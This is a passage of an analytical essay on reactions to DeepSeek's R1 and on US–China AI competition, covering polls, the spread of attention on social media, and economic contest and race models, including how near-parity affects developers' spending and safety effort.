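People who thought the gap had nearly closed had a reasonable case. R1 came close to o1 within months, and few Americans had heard of the company that made it. The investor Marc Andreessen compared it with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Aravind Srinivas, who founded the AI search company Perplexity, was impressed by the engineering and told CNBC that DeepSeek had halved its computing needs, without losing accuracy, by switching to a more compact way of storing numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought this showed China was innovating as well as copying.

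The same article quotes the entrepreneur Neal Khosla, who called DeepSeek a Chinese state "psyop" and accused it of faking its low cost. Outright fakery is unlikely, because an estimate based on V3's dimensions came close to the computing time DeepSeek reported.

More careful sceptics accepted that R1 was good and denied that it changed who was winning. Huw Roberts made this argument in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by a British defence think tank. He gave three main reasons:

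- The export controls had not yet had their full effect, as Allen and Amodei also argued.
- Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had experimented with them.
- DeepSeek had published its models, so American companies could adopt its improvements and run them on far more chips.

He concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term, but his argument depended heavily on more computing power continuing to produce better models. He also thought China might win by using cheap models throughout its economy while American companies concentrated on building larger ones. Americans would then notice their mistake slowly, through lower productivity rather than a single shock.

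Michael Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, collected its fellows' divided views in *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction*. Michael Horowitz thought American companies were still ahead, but that being first might bring only a limited advantage, since DeepSeek had built on existing models. Sebastian Mallaby dined with machine learning scientists on the day of the market fall and found them excited. The academics among them had ideas they could not afford to test, and they hoped cheaper training would let them compete again. Adam Segal described national pride in China, but said nobody there thought the competition was over.

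Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California research institute, partly agreed with both sides. He said American companies had believed they were two years ahead, but their lead now looked more like three to six months, and the two countries might even be level on algorithms. Yet in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, Goodrich (2025) called the market panic "mostly a misunderstanding". He said DeepSeek had needed a large supercomputer for its experiments and would need many more powerful chips to make further progress. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks when it stopped accepting new users after R1's release, but Goodrich suspected the real reason was a shortage of computing power.

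Goodrich's position is consistent because the two sides were mostly answering different questions. One was how large the American lead was in January 2025, and the other was whether China would go on to overtake the US. The belief in a two-year lead was clearly wrong by then, and tests had shown this for some time. The sceptics have done better so far on the second question, since no Chinese model in Epoch's comparison matched o3 during 2025. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), by the security threat analysis company Recorded Future, combined the two answers, putting Chinese models three to six months behind and judging that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

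### What opinion polls found

Two months before R1's release, the Reagan Foundation's *2024 National Defense Survey* (2024) found Americans fairly evenly split on whether the United States or China had superiority in AI. Of those who thought the United States was ahead, 65 per cent expected it to extend its advantage over the next five years, and 24 per cent expected China to close the gap.

The polls taken soon after R1 measured worry more than belief. Issues & Insights (2025) reported on a poll of 1,478 adults, taken in the last days of January, about how concerned they were about China "potentially surpassing" the United States. A person can be very concerned about that while believing that the United States is far ahead. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), pollsters for ARI, an advocacy group, told voters that China's latest models were on a par with American ones before asking for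 their reaction, so the results can't show how many voters already believed it.

Later polls did ask about the two countries' standing. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported a Gallup survey about the next decade. Two polls in June 2026 asked who was ahead at the time, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and one by the London consultancy Public First. The Public First poll questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Futurism reported the American results.

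| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan Foundation, 8–14 November 2024 | 2,510 US adults, with most questions put to about half | Which country has superiority in AI | US 34%, about equal 32%, China 25% |
| ARI, 13–15 February 2025 | 2,076 registered US voters | Reaction to Chinese models being "on par" | Security threat 47%, economic threat 30%, not concerned 23% |
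| Gallup, published September 2025 | Americans | Whether the US will have the most advanced AI in a decade | 15% confident that it will |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Which country is more advanced in developing AI | China 36%, US 12%, about equal 18%, not sure 33% |
| Public First, June 2026 | US respondents in a 15-country poll | Which country leads in AI | US 51%, China 24%, don't know 25% |

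Comparing the Reagan Foundation's figures with Pew's suggests a large loss of confidence. Pew had many more undecided respondents, but the change remains among people who chose an answer. The share of them putting China ahead rose from about 27 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share putting the United States ahead fell from 37 to 18 per cent.

Public First's result makes that comparison hard to trust. In the same month as Pew's survey, twice as many of Public First's American respondents chose the United States as chose China. Pew let people answer that the countries were about equal, while Public First's three reported answers did not include a tie. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who told Pew "about equal" had picked the United States, the United States would have had only 30 per cent. The wording or the sample must account for much of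 the rest, and either could also explain part of the apparent change since 2024. Other news in the seventeen months between R1 and the 2026 polls may also have affected opinion.

By 2026, the belief that China leads in AI was common outside the United States. Public First found that majorities held this belief in 11 of the 15 countries it surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. But the best American models were still several months ahead on most broad tests.

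Using AI does not seem to have made Americans more or less likely to think China was ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent of both chatbot users and non-users thought so. Views differed more by party, with 43 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans saying China was ahead.

### How attention spread on Bluesky

Huynh and colleagues studied when and how interest in DeepSeek spread using social media posts, which, unlike polls, are frequent enough to capture a single week. They used a mathematical model to separate two reasons a user might start posting about DeepSeek: news from outside the user's network and posts by accounts the user followed.

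They summarised the network's part in a number borrowed from the study of epidemics:

R₀ = (β / γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which a user picks up the topic from each active account they follow, γ is the rate at which active users drop it, and λ measures how strongly the pattern of follows can amplify activity. Talk can grow through the network without further news when R₀ is above 1, but it dies out when R₀ is below 1 unless news keeps arriving.

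| Community | Share of users who posted about DeepSeek | Outside response on 27 January, as a multiple of normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 | 1.03 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 | 1.28 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 | 0.74 |

AI researchers posted the most of these groups but had the smallest jump relative to their normal level, possibly because some were already discussing DeepSeek, which raised their baseline. Economists had a huge jump from a low base. Their network added little to it, so on 27 January they seem to have been reacting to news from outside their network.

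This evidence measures attention rather than belief, because a post that mocks DeepSeek counts the same as one from a user who has just decided that China is winning. The sample also over-represents prominent accounts. The model includes only one burst of outside news, on 27 January, so it counts any earlier response to R1's release as an effect of the network.

### Why a public shock can matter to insiders

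The reaction to R1 could change what Amodei and other insiders did even if they learned little from the model itself. One possible reason is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters whenever the best decision depends on what other people will do.

Suppose two American AI companies have each privately noticed that Chinese models are close. If both companies speed up, each gains 10 because it avoids being left behind. If only one speeds up, it loses 5 because it has spent money too early. A company that sees a 20 per cent chance of its rival speeding up expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 from speeding up, so it waits. If a public shock raises that chance to 90 per cent, the company expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and speeds up, even though its opinion of Chinese models has not changed. The rival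 is doing the same calculation, so each company also has to consider what the other thinks it will do.

DeepSeek's report on V3 had been public since December, but its readers could not assume that a competitor's board or a senator had also read it. After 27 January, everyone in the industry could expect everyone else to have seen Nvidia's shares fall and DeepSeek's app top the charts.

Amodei's essay may be an example. He wrote that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", although by his own account the important release was a month old. His readers' knowledge of DeepSeek had changed that week much more than his own. A simpler explanation is that he had wanted stronger controls for some time and now had a large audience. Schmidt's call for investment also fits that explanation. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to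 know what companies and officials thought their counterparts believed before and after 27 January, which public statements rarely reveal.

Common knowledge also matters less to some people than to others. A small business choosing a cheaper chatbot can ignore what its competitors have heard about DeepSeek, but an investor who expects other investors to sell has to consider what they have heard.

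## What contest models predict when rivals are nearly level

In the example of two companies deciding whether to speed up, the gains and losses were assumed. Contest models derive them from the value of the prize, the cost of effort and the distance between the rivals. Most predict that rivals try hardest when they are close. Their predictions differ on how much the last part of a gap matters, which side spends more, and whether level rivals might slow down together.

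### A contest for one prize

Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth V. The leader puts in x₁ units of effort and the follower x₂. A unit could be an hour of computing on one chip, and each unit costs c. The leader also has an advantage, a, which means that one unit of its effort counts as much as a units of the follower's. Its chance of winning is

a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂).

If a is 2 and both sides put in the same effort, the leader wins two times out of three.

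Each side keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly c. Differentiating each side's chance of winning gives two conditions:

- Leader: V·a·x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = c
- Follower: V·a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = c

The left-hand sides are identical except that one has x₂ where the other has x₁, so both conditions can hold only if x₁ = x₂. Calling this shared level of effort x, each side spends

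c·x = V·a / (1 + a)².

| Leader's advantage, a | Leader's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Rise in spending if the gap closes completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.160V | 56% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.222V | 12.5% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 0.247V | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250V | None |

This is the discouragement effect. A follower that is far behind gets little for its money, so it spends less, and the leader can then spend less too. Closing a large gap therefore raises spending much more than closing a small one. With a prize of $100 billion, going from a = 4 to an even contest raises each side's spending from $16 billion to $25 billion, while starting from a = 1.25 adds only about $300 million.

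Competitors act on the advantage they believe in, so their spending depends more on the perceived gap than on the measured one. If both sides thought a was 4 and then learned it was 1.25, each would spend 54 per cent more. If both already knew it was 1.25, the same public news would not change their spending.

A lag in months does not convert simply into a value of a. A four-month lead could be decisive if the prize goes to whoever passes some threshold next spring, but worth very little if the competition lasts twenty years. People who agree that China is four months behind could therefore disagree about whether the two countries are nearly level in the sense relevant to this formula.

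The formula also treats each country as a single competitor. With n equal competitors, each spends V·(n − 1)/n². If a Chinese company draws level with four equal American companies, each American company's spending falls from 0.188V to 0.160V, about 15 per cent, because its chance of winning has fallen, while total spending rises from 0.75V to 0.80V. The two-player version fits better if the American companies mainly care about beating China, and the five-player version fits better if they care just as much about beating each other.

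### When effort gets cheaper

The cost of effort, c, appears in the result only as part of c·x, each side's total spending, so if c halves for everyone, x doubles and spending stays the same. Two level rivals competing for $100 billion would each still spend $25 billion but would get twice as much computing.

Neither company can profitably keep the saving. Suppose one halves its spending to $12.5 billion, which buys the same effort as before, while its rival doubles its effort. The first company's chance of winning drops from a half to a third, so it loses $16.7 billion in expected winnings to save $12.5 billion. Amodei also argued that cheaper training would not reduce budgets, but his reason was that better models are worth more. In the contest model, rivalry alone keeps budgets from falling.

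A fall in costs has a different effect when it helps only one side. If the follower's costs halve, its money goes twice as far, so a leader that could buy twice as much as the follower can now buy only the same amount. An efficiency gain that stays secret therefore changes the rivals' relative positions. Once the follower publishes its method and the leader copies it, the gain lowers costs for everyone. DeepSeek published much of its method, so its advantage from that method should have been partly temporary.

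The result depends on V, the profit from being first, staying the same. Spending is proportional to V, so if cheap open-weight models cut V by 20 per cent, they also cut spending by 20 per cent. If lower costs create new uses for AI and expand the market, spending rises. Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, considers companies that can choose between ordinary improvements and a radical approach. Making the radical approach cheaper raises the follower's effort when it is far behind. It lowers the follower's effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind has become less costly and pulling far ahead less profitable.

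### Races in which rivals watch each other

In a real race, competitors see how the others are doing and adjust. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models this with two firms that must each complete a fixed number of steps to win a patent. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A firm without a rival would never take two steps in one period. Each firm knows its rival's position at the end of the last period but not its current move, so a follower one step behind may be able to draw level before the leader reacts.

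Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader has one step left. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has advanced further wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

| Follower's position | Leader's average spending | Follower's average spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One step behind | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Two or more steps behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |

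When two firms are level, both hurry. If one falls two steps behind, it gives up, and the leader finishes at the slower, cheaper pace. When the follower is only one step behind, both firms randomise, because the follower would catch up if the leader always took the cheaper step, but would give up if the leader always hurried, making the extra spending wasteful. In equilibrium, the leader takes the cheaper step 30 per cent of the time and the follower gives up 80 per cent of the time.

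Closing the last step doubles total spending here, whereas closing a small gap in the one-prize contest adds about 1 per cent. The results differ because luck always gives a slightly weaker side a good chance in the one-prize contest, while in the step race a small lead can be enough to guarantee victory, so both firms value it highly. How much spending rises near parity therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is, and nobody has measured that for AI.

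A follower stays in the step race only while it has a chance of getting ahead. As the delay in seeing a rival's moves approaches zero, even a tiny lead makes the follower quit. Fudenberg and colleagues also modelled research that needs a preliminary discovery before the final one. A follower has a reason to continue in this model because it may make the preliminary discovery first and take the lead. AI seems closer to this second model, since a new method such as reasoning training can change which competitors are ahead.

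In most later race models, effort rises when rivals are close, though the early results were more varied. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and any effect of competition ends after the first stage. Harris and Vickers then added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro found the same in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) for a two-stage race, in which both firms try harder if the follower catches up. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version in which the players may be unequal, also produced the discouragement effect.

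*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) is the main dissent. It models two firms that keep innovating, with no finishing line, and finds that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm that is well ahead invests to put its lead beyond reach, while one that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from pulling further ahead. AI has no obvious finishing line either, so this model may describe it better than a patent race does. If so, a company that learns its lead has shrunk might not raise its spending, because it was already spending heavily to make the lead permanent.

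### Whether the leader or the follower spends more

In the one-prize contest, the two sides spend the same amount as each other, whatever the gap between them. In the step race, the leader spends more because it has more to lose than the follower has to gain. With the numbers above, a leader one step ahead expects to make 17, each of two level firms expects to make 7, and a follower one step behind expects to make nothing. The leader would therefore lose 10 if caught, while the follower would gain only 7 by catching up. The difference of 3 arises because level rivals waste money hurrying.

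Several assumptions can reverse this order. If the two sides value the prize differently in the one-prize contest, they spend in proportion to those values, so a follower that values winning at 1.5V, perhaps because of national security, spends 1.5 times as much as a leader that values it at V. Another assumption is that the race is what economists call memoryless, meaning that a firm's chance of success today depends only on what it spends today. Past research then gives no lead, so the follower has no reason to be discouraged.

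Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, avoids the question by modelling identical AI companies. Doraszelski (2003) thought the standard models missed something important, since neither a memoryless race nor one in which laggards give way can explain the success of Celera Genomics. Celera started well behind the public Human Genome Project and, by his account, beat it to a draft of the human genome in 2000. The one-prize contest also assumes that competitors can buy as much effort as they want, but a follower may spend less than the leader because it can't buy enough chips rather than because it is discouraged.

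Laboratory evidence is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players exerted the most effort and followers the least. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment named after Harris and Vickers's paper, found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's theory.

### What happens to safety

In the models so far, effort is a single quantity. Developers also choose how much of it to spend on making their systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

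A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)·s. The follower prefers to let the leader win as long as

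s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. If e is 0.8, a lead of 0.8 is just enough for complete safety. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.125, which means an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster. When the rivals are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk. Applying the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived to two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

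| What teams know | Strong enmity (e = 1), capabilities from 0 to 2 | Weaker enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If all capabilities are public, teams take risks whenever they are close, even if both are strong. In the right-hand column, enmity is low enough and the range of capabilities narrow enough that public information is safer than private information.

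In the model, disaster can also be less likely when the leader overestimates its lead. Suppose e is still 0.8 and the leader is only 0.1 ahead, but it believes it is far ahead and chooses complete safety. The follower can then win by setting its own safety just below 0.9. The chance of disaster is about 10 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when both know how close they are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They gave each state a performance level k and set the first state's chance of winning at

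e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as m becomes infinite.

When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. If leads are very decisive, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones. If luck matters more, cutting safety gains little, and public information becomes safer than each state knowing only its own capability. In the example the three researchers plotted, this change came at m = 6.

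The researchers used the space race to illustrate the danger of a small, public gap. Within four months of Sputnik's launch, American policymakers had revived a delayed programme and put up a satellite. They used the race for long-range missiles to illustrate private information and a large believed gap. The Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States turned out to have 40 missiles and the Soviet Union four. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and could not measure m in any of them, so they are weak evidence for the model.

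Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. This seems relevant to AI, where losing companies also release powerful systems. Every state takes fewer precautions than when only the winner's matter, because others share the benefit. If both sides' precautions matter equally, losing is 90 per cent as bad as a disaster, and no state knows anyone's capability, including its own, states choose 45 per cent less safety. This applies when they would have chosen less than full safety if only the winner's precautions mattered.

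In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled states that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. When hostility is moderate, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a narrowing gap is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the opposite result for highly hostile rivals, where a larger gap brings more risk because a desperate follower may gamble.

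The number of competitors matters as well as the distance between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each continues to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

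Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This raises the risk when there are more firms than the critical number, but with fewer firms, part of the extra resources can go to safety and make the outcome safer. Cheaper computing would therefore not necessarily make a race more dangerous.

Making defeat less painful should also improve safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended Armstrong and colleagues' model to include a promise by the winner to donate part of any enormous profits. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.25. If the winner must give away half the prize, and firms consider the donated money 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and safety rises to 0.4.

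All of these models assume that safety work slows a developer down. That is probably true of long testing before release, but less clearly true of work that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably, which customers pay for. If safety work also improves the product, a close race could lead developers to do more of it.

### When level rivals might both hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg, who also worked on the 1983 patent-race models, and Koh, studies what changes when rivals can respond. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm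 is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the danger above the threshold is constant, at a rate λ. If level firms both race, their profits grow at α − β and they face the danger λ. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at g·(α − β) with no danger. Both do better by pacing if

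λ > (1 − g)·(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)·α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the rival always races, the firm would slow down only if λ is greater than that loss. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs for λ are 0.5 and 1.

| Danger, λ | What the firms can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race; permanent pacing is unstable |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
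| Above 1 | Both pace; permanent racing is unstable |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to keep pace with the threshold rather than race, but neither can make that happen alone. Pacing holds because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will see this and race too. Faster progress on safety lowers both cut-offs because firms that pace then give up less growth.

Pacing is easiest to picture between level firms. If one is ahead, it may pause until the other races to catch up, after which they pace together. The leader may refuse to pause if the safety threshold is so far below its capability that waiting would take too long. Near-parity can therefore make restraint easier, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes restraint harder. The two results are compatible because rivals in the pacing model can enforce restraint by watching each other and retaliating, while those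 in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and so cannot.

Hidden progress weakens this enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh considered a delay, L, before a firm can see what its rival has built. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L·(1 − g) before the other notices. With a four-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead is two months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, pacing fails once the delay is too long, leaving the firms in a prisoner's dilemma where both would be better off with restraint but each races anyway. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from that kind of game and suggests that incentives favour acceleration. Much of the disagreement between the two analyses is about whether rivals can detect cheating soon enough to respond.

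Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. The model has only two firms, which care about the disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Gan modelled how much racing among three AI companies might shorten a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the companies race. A shared limit on the proportion of computing used for research extends it to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the contest to fit them, so the results are not forecasts.

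Gan's comparisons between policies are more informative than his totals. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. UChicago Harris is more hopeful that a company's credible promise to go slower would lead its competitors to slow down. Gan also found that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all slow to the common-rule pace, since none could get ahead. Real open-weight releases fall far short of that, because they come after a delay and companies keep much of their research private.

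### Hindering a rival

A competitor can also improve its chances by making its rival's effort more expensive, for example by restricting the chips it can buy. In the one-prize contest, raising the follower's costs by 10 per cent multiplies the leader's advantage by 1.1, and raising the leader's costs by 10 per cent divides it by 1.1. The gain from hindering a rival can be calculated from each side's expected payoff after spending, which is V·a²/(1 + a)² for the leader and V/(1 + a)² for the follower.

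| Leader's advantage, a | Leader's gain from raising the follower's costs 10% | Follower's gain from raising the leader's costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% of V | 0.7% of V |
| 2 | 2.8% of V | 1.5% of V |
| 1.25 | 2.7% of V | 2.2% of V |
| 1 | 2.4% of V | 2.4% of V |

As the gap closes, the follower's incentive to hinder the leader grows almost fourfold. The leader's incentive to hinder the follower hardly changes, because it was already strong. If each side raises the other's costs by 10 per cent, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 9 per cent less effort for the same money.

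Contest models need a finishing line to predict that a leader will do more to hinder a rival that is catching up. Bas and Coe modelled a strong state that receives imperfect information about a weaker state's progress towards a new weapon. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result, the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of the programme does, and the strong state attacks when the weapon seems close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar argument without a formal model, warning that even unjustified fear of a rival's sudden advantage could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

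The ability to hinder a rival might also support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals, including one Eric Schmidt co-wrote in 2025, to keep the United States and China cooperating by having each threaten to sabotage the other's data centres. This threat would serve the same purpose as the threat to resume racing, but it would be far more dangerous if one side misread what the other was doing.

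### Seven predictions

If rivals learn that they are nearly level, these models predict the following:

1. Both sides raise their effort. This follows from the one-prize contest, from Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and from Grossman and Shapiro. Hörner's model is the main exception, and individual companies may spend less if the news is that they have one more rival.
2. The rise is small if the gap was already small. This comes from the one-prize contest. Fudenberg and colleagues' step race predicts a sharp rise even when a small gap closes.
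3. The leader spends at least as much as the follower. The two are equal in the one-prize contest, and the leader spends more in Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and in Grossman and Shapiro's. The prediction fails if the follower values the prize much more.
4. Shared news about cost does not cut spending. In the one-prize contest competitors buy more effort with the same money, provided that the prize keeps its value.
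5. Safety effort falls. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this most directly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model the fall is large only if a small lead is likely to decide the race.
6. Efforts to hinder the rival grow. The one-prize contest predicts this for the follower, and Bas and Coe's model predicts it for a leader whose rival is close to finishing.
7. Restraint is possible where the shared danger is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level rivals can both slow down if they fear the disaster enough and, at intermediate levels of danger, can see each other's progress soon enough.

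## Experiments with people in simulated races

Contest models are hard to test on real companies because outsiders see results, which depend on ability and luck as well as effort. In a laboratory, economists can set the prize, the cost of effort and the gap between rivals, then record how much each player spends. Their experiments mostly support the prediction that rivals try harder when they are close. The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is much weaker.

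### Effort when the gap is small

David Zizzo ran one of the first race experiments to test Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap shrinks. His results, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), gave the model little support. Level players invested more near the end of the race, as predicted. But investment tended to rise with progress anyway, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so being level may not have caused the increase. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened.

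In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory. They ran 470 two-player races with 94 people, using a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' step race. Players needed 16 points to win a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round they could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and investing 2 cost four times as much as investing 1. If both invested, each got a bonus point, which represented learning from the other's research. As in the step race, the theory predicts that level players hurry, but that a follower two points behind quits and the leader slows down.

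Players put in the most effort when they were tied, averaging about 1.7 points a round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and about 0.9 for followers. The table gives averages for small gaps, calculated from how often players chose each level of effort.

| Gap at the start of the round | Leader's average effort | Follower's average effort | Followers who invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.70 | 1.40 | 21% |
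| 3 points | 1.41 | 1.15 | 33% |
| 4 points | 1.47 | 0.78 | 53% |

Followers got discouraged gradually instead of quitting when they fell two points behind. Leaders who were two points ahead tried about as hard as tied players, so closing that gap would have changed their effort very little. These results look more like the one-prize contest, where the last part of a gap hardly matters, than the step race that the experiment was based on.

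Players' positions midway through a race depend partly on their own earlier choices, so leaders may simply be people who like to invest. The starting positions avoid this problem because Kassab and Xie assigned them and gave every player a turn on each side. They measured how far each pair's earnings fell short of the most it could have earned. In long races, the shortfall was 27 per cent from a level start, 20 per cent when one player started two points ahead and 14 per cent when the lead was four points. Most of that loss probably came from excess effort, so this is good evidence that a close start makes a race more intense.

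The two experiments gave different results on whether leaders spend more than close followers. The role of chance in each race may explain why. Progress in Zizzo's race was uncertain, so a follower could hope to catch up by luck. In Kassab and Xie's race, each investment bought a known number of points and players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, so followers had less reason to keep spending.

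*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) studied the effect of fiercer competition between firms' products. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, players who were level invested more in research and players who were behind invested less. In 2010, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo tested races with no finishing line, partly to examine Hörner's theory. Their players responded less to rule changes than the theory predicted. Their behaviour fitted better with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often.

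### Overspending and discouragement

In most contest experiments, people spend more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, cites a sample of 30 experiments with lottery contests, which work like the one-prize contest. Average effort was 72 per cent above the prediction. If two evenly matched rivals for a $100 billion prize overspent by that much, each would spend $43 billion instead of $25 billion, for a total of $86 billion. In some experiments the average player lost money.

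Part of the reason seems to be that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta had players compete for a cash prize and then for no prize. Those who spent money just to be named the winner also spent more when there was a prize. Other explanations include mistakes, impulsiveness and wanting to earn more than the other player.

Overspending also depends on the contest's rules. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) compared lotteries, all-pay auctions (where the highest effort always wins) and tournaments (where the best combination of effort and luck wins). Overspending was generally lowest in tournaments. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) adds that two-player all-pay auctions do not always produce overspending. It appears in contests with several stages, and in some of those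 it did not shrink as players gained experience.

People overspend in uneven contests as well as close ones, so how much rivals spend is a poor guide to how close they think the race is. A change in their spending after news about the gap is more informative.

Experiments have generally supported the discouragement effect. Sheremeta lists studies that found it in lotteries, all-pay auctions and tournaments. In contests with several stages, effort also falls as one player pulls ahead. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the effect is stronger for the weaker player, whereas the one-prize contest model predicts that both sides cut spending equally. On this point the experiments support the models in which the leader spends more, though Zizzo's result is an exception.

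Experiments also support the prediction about extra competitors. Total effort rises when more people compete, but effort per person may fall.

### Safe and unsafe moves

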